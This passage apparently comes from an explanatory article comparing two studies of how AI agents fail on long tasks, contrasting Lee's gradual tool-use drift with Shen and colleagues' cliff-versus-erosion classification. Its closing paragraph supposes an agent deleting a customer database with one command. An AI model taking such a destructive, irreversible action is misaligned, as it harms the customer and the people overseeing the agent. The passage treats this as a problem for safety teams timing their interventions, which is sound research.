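Failure may have caused part of the final gap rather than resulted from it. In that example, the canonical set includes the tools for writing the output file and declaring the task complete. A run that gets stuck never uses them, so its adherence is lower whatever went wrong. Lee concedes that an unmeasured factor could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment that would put some drifting runs back on the path.

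Lee's other evidence for gradual drift is that after a call off the path, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. The analysis compares calls within the same run, so lasting differences between runs can't explain this, but a stretch of work that needs several unusual tools in a row could. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones, so most of this persistence occurs whether or not the agent fails.

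The October study gives only limited support to the idea of a single decisive step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss in a smoothed curve, and *erosion* otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In an erosion, the "decisive" step only has the largest of several losses, and its position is hard to estimate. A second, weaker agent gave a similar result, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median position of 27%. However, more than half of its continuations ran out of steps.

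The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Most failures in the October study were gradual, as Lee argues, but the chance of success often began to fall well before the choice of tools would have shown it. Applying both measures to the same runs would test this directly.

Safety violations could follow a different pattern. An agent can delete a customer database with one command, even if it came to that decision slowly, and it cannot make up for the deletion later the way a coding agent can repair a bad edit. A safety team would need risk curves for unsafe episodes to know how early it could have intervened, and neither study provides them.
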